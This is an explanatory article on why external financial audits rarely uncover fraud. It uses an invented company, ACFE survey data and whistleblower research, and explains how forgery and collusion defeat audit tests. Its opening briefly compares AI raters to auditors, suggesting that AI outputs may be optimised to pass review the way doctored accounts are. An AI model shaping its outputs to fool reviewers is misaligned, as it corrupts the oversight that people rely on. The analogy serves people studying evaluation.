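# How rarely external financial audits uncover fraud, and what that implies for people who rate AI outputs

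## What an external audit is and what kinds of fraud there are

An external audit is a yearly examination of an organisation's financial statements by an independent accounting firm, which ends in a published opinion. The financial statements are the balance sheet, the income statement, the cash flow statement and the notes that explain them. Managers prepare these documents. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers rely on them without seeing the accounting records behind them, so they want an outsider to check them. Most countries legally require audits of listed companies, and banks often require them of smaller companies before lending.

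External auditors have duties concerning fraud, and many people think an audit is a search for it. But in surveys of fraud examiners, external auditors were the first to discover only a few percent of frauds, while tips exposed about four in ten. Fraud examiners, auditors and regulators explain the auditors' low figure in different ways. It is also relevant to raters, the people whose judgements of AI outputs developers use to train or approve AI systems. A rater may face outputs that training has optimised to pass review, much as an auditor may face accounts that a manager has doctored.

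### One audit from acceptance to signature

Calder Pumps is an invented company listed in the United States. It makes and sells $200 million of water pumps a year and earns $20 million before tax. Its auditor works under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies.

Calder pays the accounting firm that audits its accounts. Under US law, Calder's audit committee, a group of directors from outside the management, chooses the firm and sets the fee. Before it accepts the job, the firm checks that it is independent of Calder. PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general duties, requires independence both in fact and in appearance, which means that a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would think the firm capable of impartial judgement. The firm would fail that test if its audit partner owned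 Calder shares. It also checks that it has staff who understand manufacturing, and it asks the previous auditor why Calder changed firms.

The team then assesses risk by learning how the business works and listing the places where the accounts could be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. Calder's sales managers earn a bonus for reaching a yearly target, so one of them might book January's orders in December. PCAOB tells auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how any company records its revenue. Calder also holds old pumps that may be worth less than the books show. The higher the risk in an account, the more evidence the team must collect about it. Throughout the audit, team members must practise professional scepticism, which PCAOB describes partly as assuming neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

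Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. The legal test in PCAOB's *AS 2105* comes from the US Supreme Court, which held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have seen it as significantly altering the total information available. That test is too vague to plan an audit from, so the auditor has to turn it into a dollar amount. Many firms start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which for Calder gives $1 million. The team also sets a lower figure for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because errors that are immaterial individually can be material together. For Calder it picks $600,000, and it may go lower still for sensitive items, such as dealings with a company that one of Calder's directors owns. Some misstatements matter mainly because of their nature rather than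 their size, and PCAOB concedes that it is ordinarily not practical to design tests to find them.

A control is a routine that stops or catches errors. Calder's accounts department, for example, pays a supplier only if the purchase order, the warehouse's receipt and the invoice agree. The audit team picks 25 payments from across the year and looks for signs that a clerk made the comparison each time. If so, the team can rely on the control and examine fewer payments itself; otherwise it has to do more of the checking. At larger listed companies the auditor also issues an opinion on the controls.

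After the controls, the team checks the figures, mostly by sampling. Calder sent out 8,000 sales invoices in the year, worth $25,000 each on average. The team compares 60 of them, worth $1.5 million together, with the customers' orders and the carriers' delivery notes, and finds that they overstate sales by $3,000 in total, or 0.2%. Because it hasn't examined the other 7,940 invoices, the team applies the same rate to all $200 million of sales and estimates a likely overstatement of $400,000. It checks balances in a similar way. Members of the team visit a warehouse, count some of the pumps and compare the count with the stock records. They find that old models, which no customer has ordered for two years, are recorded at $700,000 more than they would sell for.

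The best evidence for some balances comes from outside the company. The books show $15 million in the bank and $30 million owed by customers, so the team asks the bank and a selection of the customers to confirm those amounts in writing. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies directly, so that nobody at Calder can intercept or alter them. A request can state the balance and ask the customer to agree, or it can leave a blank for the customer to fill in. The blank form may yield more reliable evidence, but fewer customers may answer it. A letter that asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees is not enough by itself, since a customer who doesn't reply may never have read it. If a customer does not answer at all, the team follows up, then looks for other evidence that the debt is real, such as a payment that arrived after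 the year's end or shipping papers from an outside carrier. For cash, the team can view the account on the bank's secure website.

Nearly every audit involves confirmation, according to the PCAOB. It rewrote the confirmation rules for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, because auditors and the parties they contact now often communicate electronically and through intermediary firms. The method depends on an honest reply, and a customer who has agreed to lie will confirm a false balance.

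The team adds up the projected error in sales and the overvalued stock, which come to $1.1 million, above materiality. Calder's finance director agrees to write down the old pumps, which leaves $400,000 uncorrected. A partner who took no part in the work reviews the main judgements. The partner in charge then signs an unqualified, or clean, opinion, which means that the statements as a whole present Calder's finances fairly in all material respects. The firm would have had to publish an opinion setting out its objection if the finance director had refused the write-down, and to decline to give an opinion or resign if Calder had withheld the evidence.

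By signing the opinion, the auditor gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The PCAOB attaches no percentage to that confidence. The assurance covers both error and fraud, but only where the effect on the accounts is material, so a clerk who stole $20,000 from Calder would not make the opinion wrong. Calder's managers remain responsible for the statements, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion.

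### Internal audit and fraud examination

Internal audit is a department within an organisation that checks its operations and controls throughout the year. Its staff can revisit the same site and look into waste or safety as well as accounting. They report to managers and directors instead of the public. Both kinds of audit are common in organisations where fraud happens. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its certified examiners about the cases they have investigated. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 83% of the victim organisations had external audits of their financial statements at the time of the fraud and 80% had an internal audit department.

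A fraud examination differs from an external audit because it starts from a suspicion. Examiners should begin only if they have predication, which means circumstances that would lead a reasonable, trained and prudent person to believe that a fraud has occurred, is occurring or will occur. The known facts should also justify each further step. An external audit takes place every year whether or not anyone suspects fraud.

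A case in ACFE's *Planning and Conducting a Fraud Examination* (2026), based on a real incident with the names changed, involves external audit, internal audit and fraud examination at one company. Bailey Books, a textbook publisher with $226 million in annual sales, employs an outside accounting firm because its investors and lenders require audited statements. It also has five internal auditors and refers every internal fraud matter to a fraud examiner, Loren Bridges. An anonymous caller tells Bridges that he has supplied Bailey for years and that the purchasing manager, Linda Reed Collins, has been squeezing him out. The caller may be right, or he may have a grudge. Bridges starts with the worst explanation that fits, that a rival supplier is bribing someone in purchasing, and sets out to test it. The test is to check whether one supplier gets an unusually large share of the orders, whether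 Bailey pays too much for its paper, and whether any buyer lives beyond a buyer's salary. ACFE also tells examiners to look for evidence that no fraud took place, and to revise the theory when the facts do not fit it.

Bridges can spend weeks testing a theory about a named person in one department, while the accounting firm has to give an opinion on Bailey's books as a whole and has no particular suspicion. If the paper arrived and the invoices match the orders, the firm's tests of purchases may well find nothing odd.

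### The three kinds of occupational fraud

Occupational fraud is deliberately misusing an employer's resources or assets for personal gain through one's job. ACFE divides it into three kinds. Asset misappropriation is stealing or misusing what the employer owns. Corruption is misusing influence in a business transaction to gain a benefit, in violation of one's duty to the employer. Financial statement fraud is deliberately misstating or omitting material information in an organisation's financial reports. The figures below come from 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories.

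| Kind of fraud | Example | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset misappropriation | A clerk pays invoices from a company that exists only on paper | 90% | $100,000 |
| Corruption | A buyer takes a bribe to favour one supplier | 45% | $150,000 |
| Financial statement fraud | A manager books sales that never took place | 6% | $1,000,000 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several kinds of fraud. Asset misappropriation was the only kind in 53% of cases, and another 33% combined it with corruption but not financial statement fraud. Corruption was the only kind in 8% of cases, and financial statement fraud in 1%. All other cases of financial statement fraud also involved asset misappropriation, corruption or both.

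These medians probably run high, because ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so small thefts that no examiner looked into are missing. The "loss" in a financial statement fraud is the gross amount of the misstatement, not money that anyone took, because the real harm falls on many shareholders and lenders and is very hard to add up. The $1,000,000 in the table therefore does not mean that such a fraud costs ten times as much as a theft.

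The three kinds of fraud affect the accounts an auditor examines in very different ways. Financial statement fraud puts a false figure in the accounts or leaves one out. The misstatement or omission is material by definition, so it falls within what the audit opinion covers. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, describes two types of misstatement that are relevant to the auditor, those from fraudulent reporting and those from misappropriation of assets.

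Misappropriation does affect the accounts, though often only slightly. If a storeman at Calder steals pumps and nobody adjusts the records, the balance sheet lists stock that is no longer there. If a clerk pays a sham consultant, the money has left the company and the books show a cost, so the profit figure can be correct even though the cost is falsely described. In both cases, the auditor is concerned only if the misstatement is material. In ACFE's data, three-quarters of asset misappropriation cases involved losses of $500,000 or less, which is half of Calder's materiality figure. But more than a third of the victim organisations had yearly revenue under $50 million, and at a company that small a theft of $100,000 could well be material.

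Corruption is the kind of fraud most likely to leave the accounts accurate. Suppose Calder's buyer takes a $150,000 bribe from a steel supplier and lets the supplier overcharge. The steel arrives, the invoice is genuine, and the accounts correctly record what Calder paid. The supplier pays the buyer personally, so the bribe never enters Calder's books. *AS 2401* does not list corruption as a separate type of fraud, and in the cases that involved only corruption, the financial statements may have contained no false figures.

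### Detection share and detection likelihood

Detection share is the percentage of discovered frauds that a given method found first. Detection likelihood is the percentage of all frauds committed that are ever discovered, by any method. If employees commit 1,000 frauds, 400 are discovered, and external auditors are the first to find 20 of those, then the detection share of external audit is 5% (20 of 400) and the detection likelihood is 40% (400 of 1,000).

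Calculating the first percentage takes only a list of known cases, which fraud examiners can supply. Calculating the second requires a count of the frauds that nobody found, and ACFE accepts that, because of deception and concealment, it may never be possible to fully measure the true extent of fraud.

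## The fraud examiners' view: people inside find most frauds

Fraud examiners say external auditors detect a small share of frauds because people close to a fraud usually come across it first, without searching. A colleague sees the stock leave, a supplier hears that a rival is paying the buyer, or a customer gets a reminder for a bill he has already paid. An external auditor works mainly from the records, often months later, when the fraudster has had time to make them look right. On this view, an organisation will find more fraud by making it easy for people to report what they have seen than by examining more records.

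Suppose a storeman at Calder Pumps secretly sells pumps and writes them off as damaged. The forklift driver who loads the van knows the pumps were undamaged. The auditors' stock count matches the records because the storeman has already adjusted them. The auditors could still uncover the theft by asking why so many pumps were damaged, but they would need a reason to ask.

ACFE's 2026 survey supports the point about records. Fraudsters tried to hide their fraud in 89% of cases, most often by forging paper documents (39%) or altering genuine ones (33%). The survey also gives some idea of what colleagues can notice. In 39% of cases the culprit was living beyond their means, and in 17% they were unusually close to a supplier or customer. ACFE emphasizes that 84% of culprits showed at least one such warning sign, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because its list had about 20 traits,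 including money trouble and divorce, and it had no comparison group of honest employees.

### What the 2026 survey measured

ACFE ran the survey online from July to September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. Respondents described their largest recent case and answered questions about the culprit, the victim and how the fraud was first discovered. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the respondent was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. ACFE left blanks and "don't know" answers out of its percentages, so the number of cases behind each percentage varies by question.

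The table compares the 2026 answers on how frauds were first detected with those in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* and *Occupational Fraud 2022*. Columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| How the fraud first came to light | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| Internal audit | 16% | 14% | 15% |
| Management review | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Document examination | 6% | 6% | 5% |
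| Account reconciliation | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| By accident | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| External audit | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Confession | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Other | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Tips have been the most common way of finding fraud in every edition of the examiners' survey since 1996. External audits found about 2% of frauds in 2026, half their share four years earlier, but different examiners answer each time, so the fall may not mean that auditors have got worse. A lack of auditors doesn't explain the low figure, because 83% of the victims had external audits, and counting only those victims would raise the share to just about 2.4%.

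In the 2026 column, internal audit, management review, document examination, account reconciliation and the two kinds of monitoring together found 43% of the frauds, the same share as tips. The column therefore does not show that tips generally find more fraud than checking records does. Internal auditors found 15% of the frauds, more than external auditors did, although internal audit departments were about as common among the victims as external audits. Internal auditors are at the organization all year, and they can follow up a small discrepancy that an external auditor would pass over as immaterial.

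So the survey shows an advantage for insiders more clearly than an advantage for tips over records. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so their reports exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds. The organisation's own checks found another 43%, which brings the insiders' share to about two-thirds, assuming that staff did the examining and reconciling.

### External auditors find larger frauds

ACFE also publishes a table of losses by detection method, which covers only 1,044 cases. External audit found 37 of them, or 3.5%. Tips account for 33% of the cases in this table but 43% in the full survey, so the table slightly overstates every other method's share. If tips were at 43%, external audit's share would be about 3%.

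The median loss in those 37 cases was $334,000, against $138,000 for frauds exposed by tips. The gap is proportionally wider at the lower end, where a quarter of the tip cases involved $28,000 or less and a quarter of the external audit cases involved $104,000 or less. The exact median for external audit is uncertain with so few cases, and another chart in the same report puts it at $375,000. But the external audit median was also higher than the median for tips in the previous two editions, at $227,000 against $155,000 in 2024 and $219,000 against $117,000 in 2022.

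Part of the reason must be materiality, since auditors design their tests to catch large misstatements. Time may also matter. In the 2026 survey, the typical fraud found by an external auditor had lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for one exposed by a tip. Losses grow the longer a fraud lasts, from a median of $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months to $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. A fraud has more time to grow before a yearly audit than before a tip from a colleague, who can report it at any time. We cannot separate the two explanations using ACFE's figures.

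Counting cases therefore somewhat understates how much fraud external auditors find. Multiplying each method's number of cases by its average loss, with the most extreme losses capped as ACFE caps them, gives external audit about 5% of the losses in the table and tips about 28%.

### Who sends tips, and what hotlines and rewards add

After employees, the largest sources of tips in 2026 were customers (21%) and suppliers (11%), so "people inside" is too narrow a description of the informants. Anonymous tips made up 14% of the total. The anonymous caller in the Bailey Books case knew that his own orders had stopped but knew nothing about the company's accounts.

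Among tips that came through a formal channel, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% a telephone line. Many whistleblowers skip these channels and tell a person they know, most often their direct supervisor (32% of such reports in 2026). Hardly any tell the external auditor (1% in *Occupational Fraud 2024*). So the auditor misses what staff know, both because the auditor isn't there to see it and because staff rarely report it to them.

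The best evidence for reporting channels is a comparison in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022*. Tips exposed 47% of the frauds at organisations with a hotline and 31% at those without one, while external audits exposed 2% and 7%, respectively.

Those last two figures show that the detection share counts only who found each fraud first. If Calder's forklift driver rings the hotline in March, the auditor who would have noticed the damage write-offs the following January gets no credit. A company can therefore lower its auditor's detection share by installing a hotline, even if the auditor works exactly as before.

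It is harder to know how much of the gap the hotlines cause. In the 2026 survey, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Size alone could produce some of the difference, because a larger workforce has more potential witnesses, and because a modest theft is more likely to be material at a small firm and so to catch the auditor's attention. Frauds at organisations with hotlines also ended sooner in 2026 (a median of 12 months against 17) and cost less ($100,000 against $150,000), but hotlines may not be the reason, since companies that set them up probably take other precautions too.

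ACFE claims more for fraud training than its data support. It reports that employees trained to recognise fraud were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip as untrained employees, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had been trained and 29% had not. But 67% of all victim organisations offered the training. If those percentages describe comparable cases, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely to expose the fraud.

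Only 14% of the victim organisations paid rewards to whistleblowers. Their median loss was $100,000, compared with $108,000 at the others. This was the smallest difference for any of the 18 precautions that ACFE compared, although their frauds ended four months sooner. ACFE's comparison did not account for the size of the rewards. The evidence that rewards help is stronger when they are very large, and it comes from a study that did not rely on fraud examiners.

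### Who exposed fraud at large American companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with the 2,171 class actions that shareholders brought in US federal courts from 1996 to 2004. They kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed cases that judges had dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million, and cases that seemed to rest more on bad luck than on deceit, which left 216. Nearly all such cases settle without an admission of guilt, so these are alleged frauds.

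To find out who exposed each fraud, the researchers read about 800 news articles per case. They looked for whoever set events in motion, often someone other than the person the press had called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually named. A law student and at least one of the researchers coded each case separately, and the researchers repeated the coding a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they had chosen.

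The company's own managers or directors brought 64 of the 216 frauds to light, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Other parties exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other government or self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
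| Journalists | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Auditors do better in this sample than in ACFE's surveys, exposing 16 of 216 frauds, or 7.4%, when those disclosed by managers and directors are included. One would expect a higher figure, because these are listed companies accused of misleading their investors. Over half of the 152 cases led to a correction of the published accounts, as did 88% of the auditors' 16 cases. The auditors' cases also tended to be smaller, with median fines and settlements of $16.5 million, against $34 million for all 152. This is consistent with ACFE's finding that auditors catch the larger frauds, because almost every case in this sample would be enormous by ACFE's standards.

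The classification does affect the result. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) put auditors at 14% and employees at 19%.

The study only partly supports the fraud examiners' view. Employees exposed the largest share of frauds, but that share was only 17%. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information made a party about 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. They explain this much as examiners do, saying that employees come across the relevant facts in their ordinary work, while a short seller has to dig for them. But the effect was no longer statistically detectable when they gave more weight to the cases with the largest settlements. Outsiders seem to find it worthwhile to dig when enough money is at stake. The study may also undercount employees, because the data could list a journalist as the discoverer when the story came from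 a secret informant.

Employees have good reasons to keep quiet. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers hid their names. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change sharply. But under the False Claims Act, an American who reports a fraud on the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In the three such cases in the sample that had settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

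The researchers used this law to test whether money encourages people to report fraud. Health care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how heavily the government regulates an industry and how many layers of management its companies have. The prospect of a reward didn't seem to encourage baseless claims, since a smaller proportion of suits were frivolous in health care than in other industries. However, the percentages imply only about 17 health care cases, of which employees exposed about seven. Three or four different outcomes would have changed the gap considerably, so the size of the effect is uncertain even if its direction is believable.

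Auditors had weaker incentives. Half of the 16 who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out through another outside party and 5% for large companies in general. The researchers found no clear evidence that exposing a fraud won an auditor new clients.

The auditors' share of externally exposed frauds also rose over time, from 6% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to 24% afterwards. Congress passed the law after Enron and other scandals. It stopped audit firms from selling consulting work to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, and required auditors to assess companies' controls. A new auditing standard on fraud appeared in the same year. Dyck and colleagues could not tell which change mattered, or whether the improvement would last. The 24% amounts to about nine cases, too few to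 establish a new norm, but the rise is still evidence against the claim that the nature of the job fixes the auditors' share.

### Frauds that never reach an examiner

ACFE's figures cover only the cases that came to its examiners. ACFE conceded in 2024 that some of its findings probably reflect how often different kinds of organisation hire its members, not how much fraud those organisations suffer. This is a real limitation, but the resulting biases do not all run in the same direction.

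Several features of the survey probably make external audit look worse than it is. Internal auditors made up 22% of the respondents in 2026 and external auditors 2%, so a fraud found by an internal audit department was more likely to be included. If an external auditor spots a theft and the finance director quietly dismisses the thief, no examiner may hear of it. ACFE's requirement that the culprit be known may matter too, because a tip often names someone, whereas an auditor may find a shortfall that nobody can trace to a person. Only 6% of the cases involved financial statement fraud, the kind that auditors are most concerned with.

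Other features of the sample inflate the external auditors' share of discoveries. It leans towards big frauds, which they are relatively good at finding. It also leaves out small thefts that a supervisor notices and settles on the spot, nearly all of which would count as discoveries by people inside.

Nobody can work out the net effect from the survey alone. The share of frauds revealed by the company itself varies widely with how cases are collected. Dyck and colleagues found that the company was the source in 32% of their own cases, in 49% to 58% of the cases in two samples of companies that had corrected their accounts, and in 71% of a sample built from SEC enforcement actions.

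The range is narrower for external auditors. They found 7% of the frauds at organisations without a hotline, and 7.4% in the lawsuit sample, which does not rely on fraud examiners. If those figures are nearer the truth than ACFE's latest figure of 2%, then ACFE's is too low by a factor of three or four. But external auditors would match tips only if the 2026 survey had missed about twenty frauds found by external auditors for each one it recorded, and had missed none found by tips. These percentages are shares of detected frauds, not the chance that an audit will uncover a particular fraud.

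## The auditors' view: audits are not designed to find most frauds

External auditors say they find few frauds because their job is to find misstatements large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, and most frauds are much smaller. They also say that people who commit frauds large enough to matter often know what auditors check and prepare evidence that will pass. Auditing rules support both claims, but they also require auditors to do more about fraud than this defence suggests.

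### What the two main standards require

Calder's auditors follow PCAOB's *AS 2401*, which covers companies listed in the United States. Many other countries use ISA 240, the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The latest version, IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2026. If a company's year starts in January, its auditors can still use the older version for the 2026 accounts. Britain's edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, which the Financial Reporting Council revised in March 2026, has the same start date.

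Both standards require auditors to plan and carry out the audit to get reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud. Both leave the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud with managers and directors. Guidance from the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for American audit firms, divides responsibility the same way (CAQ, 2021).

The American standard, set by the PCAOB, also defines fraud narrowly for the purposes of an audit, as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement. By this definition, the clerk who stole $20,000 from Calder committed a crime but not a fraud. An auditor who finds the theft should still tell Calder's managers, but doesn't have to look for it. Neither standard requires auditors to decide whether anybody has broken the law.

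Management override is when a manager bypasses the controls that bind everyone else. Calder's accounts department pays a supplier only if three documents agree, but the finance director can order a clerk to pay anyway, or post an entry to the ledger himself. Both standards require auditors to assume this risk exists at every company, however honest the managers seem, and to respond in at least three ways. The auditor tests journal entries, the individual postings that make up the ledger, and compares past estimates with what happened later. If Calder set aside $3 million for warranty claims and then paid out $5 million, its managers may be deliberately underestimating costs to raise profit. The auditor also checks whether any large and unusual deal has a genuine business purpose.

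The IAASB warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees, because managers can manipulate the records and override the controls that would stop their staff. The ACFE's 2026 survey is consistent with this. Frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months and cost $475,000, against 8 months and $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. However, these figures include frauds discovered by people other than auditors, and executives also have fewer superiors who might notice.

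PCAOB concedes that an audit "rarely involves the authentication" of documents, and that auditors are neither trained as experts in authentication nor expected to be. The international rule requires auditors to investigate if something makes them believe that a document may be false, but they need not run tests designed to find such signs. IAASB lists signs that might raise a doubt, such as duplicated serial numbers, an unfamiliar logo, or an electronic file edited after its supposed completion date. The auditor can then contact the other party to the document, bring in an expert or use software that checks authenticity.

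Both standards warn that collusion may lead an auditor to find false evidence persuasive. The PCAOB adds that this can happen to an auditor who has done the work properly. This matters to the profession because a clean opinion on fraudulent accounts therefore doesn't prove that the audit was bad.

### What the 2025 revision changed

All 16 members of the international board approved the revision in March 2025, after the board received 89 responses to a draft. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), in which the board's staff explain its decisions, records a sharp disagreement about forged documents. The old standard told auditors that they "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to think otherwise. The board deleted that sentence. Accounting firms objected that readers might think the deletion gave auditors a wider duty to check authenticity. Regulators wanted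 the board to go further and remove the same idea from ISA 200, the general standard on an auditor's objectives, but the board left that to another project.

The deletion therefore changes less than it seems to. Under the new text, auditors still have no duty to look for forgeries, and the general standard still lets them accept documents as genuine. The board also chose not to ask auditors for a "suspicious mindset", and avoided words such as "challenge", because it wanted to keep an audit distinct from a forensic investigation.

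Other changes may have more effect. If a company has a whistleblower programme, the auditor must now find out how it works and how managers deal with the allegations they receive. Any allegation that reaches the auditor this way counts as suspected fraud, and the auditor must look into it. At Calder, an auditor following the new rule could learn in the autumn what the forklift driver had reported in March. This would improve the audit, but it wouldn't raise the auditors' detection share, since a survey would still credit the driver's tip.

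The revision also requires auditors to design their tests without bias towards evidence that supports the managers' account. Before finishing, they must reassess whether they have enough evidence about the fraud risks they identified. They must understand any fraud they find or suspect before they can dismiss it as clearly inconsequential. For listed companies, the published report must include any fraud matters that were among the most significant in the audit, under a heading that mentions fraud.

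The old text described the auditor's duty and the limits of an audit in one paragraph. The board separated them and added that the limits do not justify settling for less than persuasive evidence. It refused to lengthen the list of limits. Some respondents wanted the list to mention that auditors can't seize documents or interrogate people, but the board thought this was already well understood and would obscure what auditors must do.

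### Most frauds fall below materiality

Marden Foods is an invented company with a pre-tax profit of $80 million. Its auditor uses the 5% rule of thumb and sets materiality at $4 million. The median fraud in ACFE's 2026 survey cost $104,000, so Marden's employees could commit 38 such frauds in a year without the total reaching $4 million.

Most of the larger frauds in the survey would also fall below Marden's materiality. Three-quarters of all cases cost no more than $600,000, which is 15% of that threshold. The typical fraud lasted 12 months, so one that began in July would be split between two years' accounts, with a smaller effect on each.

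The comparison favours auditors because Marden is large. A company that earns $2 million before tax would have a materiality of $100,000, just below the median fraud. And in ACFE's survey, organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group. So materiality explains why an auditor would miss a typical theft at Marden, but it is a much weaker explanation at a small family firm whose bank requires an audit.

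It also works less well for financial statement fraud, which is by definition material to the company whose accounts it distorts. In ACFE's survey, a quarter of those cases involved losses of $4.8 million or more, which would exceed even Marden's materiality threshold.

The 5% figure is a custom rather than a rule. When the SEC issued guidance on materiality in 1999, auditors often agreed to leave errors uncorrected if they were less than 5% of net income, according to Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements*. The SEC's staff accepted the percentage as a first step, but wrote in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) that a misstatement is not immaterial simply because it falls below a numerical threshold.

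Companies also use this flexibility to treat larger errors as immaterial. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, read companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers had judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. The SEC had chosen to ask about these cases, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that the threshold used in practice can be well above 5%.

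A small fraud can be material because of who committed it or why. The IAASB tells auditors that they should ordinarily treat a fraud by senior managers as material whatever the amount, since it casts doubt on the people responsible for the company's controls. A modest misstatement may also be material if it lets a company meet the conditions of a loan. But who committed a fraud and why matter mostly once somebody has found it. If Marden's chief executive charged a $5,000 family holiday to the company, an auditor who learned of it would have to take it seriously, but tests that look for a $4 million misstatement would be unlikely to find it.

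### How concealment defeats each test

The second part of the auditors' defence concerns frauds that are large enough to matter. Suppose Calder's finance director wants to raise reported profit, so he invents $4 million of pump sales to a distributor called Northgate Supply. Calder's materiality is $1 million, so its auditors have undertaken to look for a fraud of this size. The director can forge the paperwork for the sales, or he can persuade Northgate's owner to help him.

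**Document inspection.** If the audit team's sample of sales includes a Northgate invoice, the director hands over a forged order and delivery note. The team might notice that a serial number appears twice, but it would not normally have the documents authenticated. With an accomplice, the director doesn't need to forge anything. Northgate signs a real order and takes delivery of real pumps, while a side letter in the owner's desk lets him return them all in January. Every document the team sees is genuine, and the PCAOB acknowledges that an auditor may not discover such a side agreement.

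To get third-party confirmation, the team writes to Northgate and asks whether it owes Calder $4 million. The director can't intercept the letter, but if Northgate's owner is in on the scheme, the owner can falsely confirm the debt. If Northgate doesn't exist, the director can supply the address of a friend who will answer for it. A payment from Northgate after the year's end would normally reassure the team, but the director could lend Northgate the money through another company.

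The PCAOB suggests ways to make it harder for a customer to help a company deceive its auditors. Auditors can telephone major customers as well as write to them, ask them to confirm the terms of a contract and the absence of side agreements, and consider whether each customer could afford the purchase. The last check might raise doubts about a small distributor that suddenly owes $4 million. The others require an accomplice to tell more lies, which makes a mistake more likely.

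In an analytical comparison, the team checks whether the figures fit together. Calder normally makes a gross profit of 40% on its sales, or $80 million on $200 million. If the director adds $4 million of sales with no costs, the margin rises to 41.2%, and the team may ask why. He can say that Calder raised its prices in November, and a sales manager who knows about the scheme can say the same. The PCAOB gives such matching false explanations as an example of collusion.

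The director could instead keep the margin at 40% by recording $2.4 million of costs and removing that value of pumps from the stock records. But the pumps would still be in the warehouse, and a stock count would find too many. An accomplice solves this too. If Northgate takes the pumps away, the stock count matches the records and the margin is normal, but Calder's profit is $1.6 million too high. The figures look plausible because most of the events behind them took place.

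In journal-entry testing, auditors search the ledger for signs that a manager has interfered. The PCAOB's standard lists typical signs, including round numbers, rarely used accounts, little or no explanation, and entries by people who don't usually make them. The standard is public, so a finance director could read the list and avoid these signs by having the usual clerk post a fake sale of $987,412 in October, to the ordinary sales account, with a normal description. To counter this, the IAASB requires auditors to vary their tests unpredictably, and both boards tell them to consider entries from the whole year as well as those at its end.

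Journal-entry tests also have a limited reach. Fraudsters created false journal entries in only 9% of the cases in ACFE's 2026 survey and altered genuine ones in 6%, while 19% of cases involved false transactions in the accounting system. A warehouse worker who steals pumps or a clerk who pays a fake supplier can use routine entries.

**Inquiry.** The auditors must ask managers, directors, internal auditors and others whether they know of any fraud, and must have managers sign a statement that they have disclosed what they know, which a dishonest finance director will sign. Asking people who aren't involved is more useful, especially as employees rarely approach an external auditor on their own. If Calder's warehouse supervisor contradicts the director, ISA 240 requires the auditor to investigate the inconsistency. That safeguard fails if the supervisor doesn't know the truth, is afraid to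 tell it, or has agreed on a story with the director.

A forged document mainly defeats the test that uses it, and it can create discrepancies that another test will reveal. Collusion is more dangerous because one accomplice in the right place can satisfy several tests at once. Auditors rely on agreement between independent sources, and when people collude, their evidence agrees but is no longer independent.

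Forgery and collusion are both common. ACFE's 2026 survey found forged paper documents in 39% of cases, two or more perpetrators in about half, and no concealment in only 11%. The median loss rose from $55,000 for one perpetrator to $324,000 for three or more, so collusion tends to go with the larger frauds that auditors are supposed to find.

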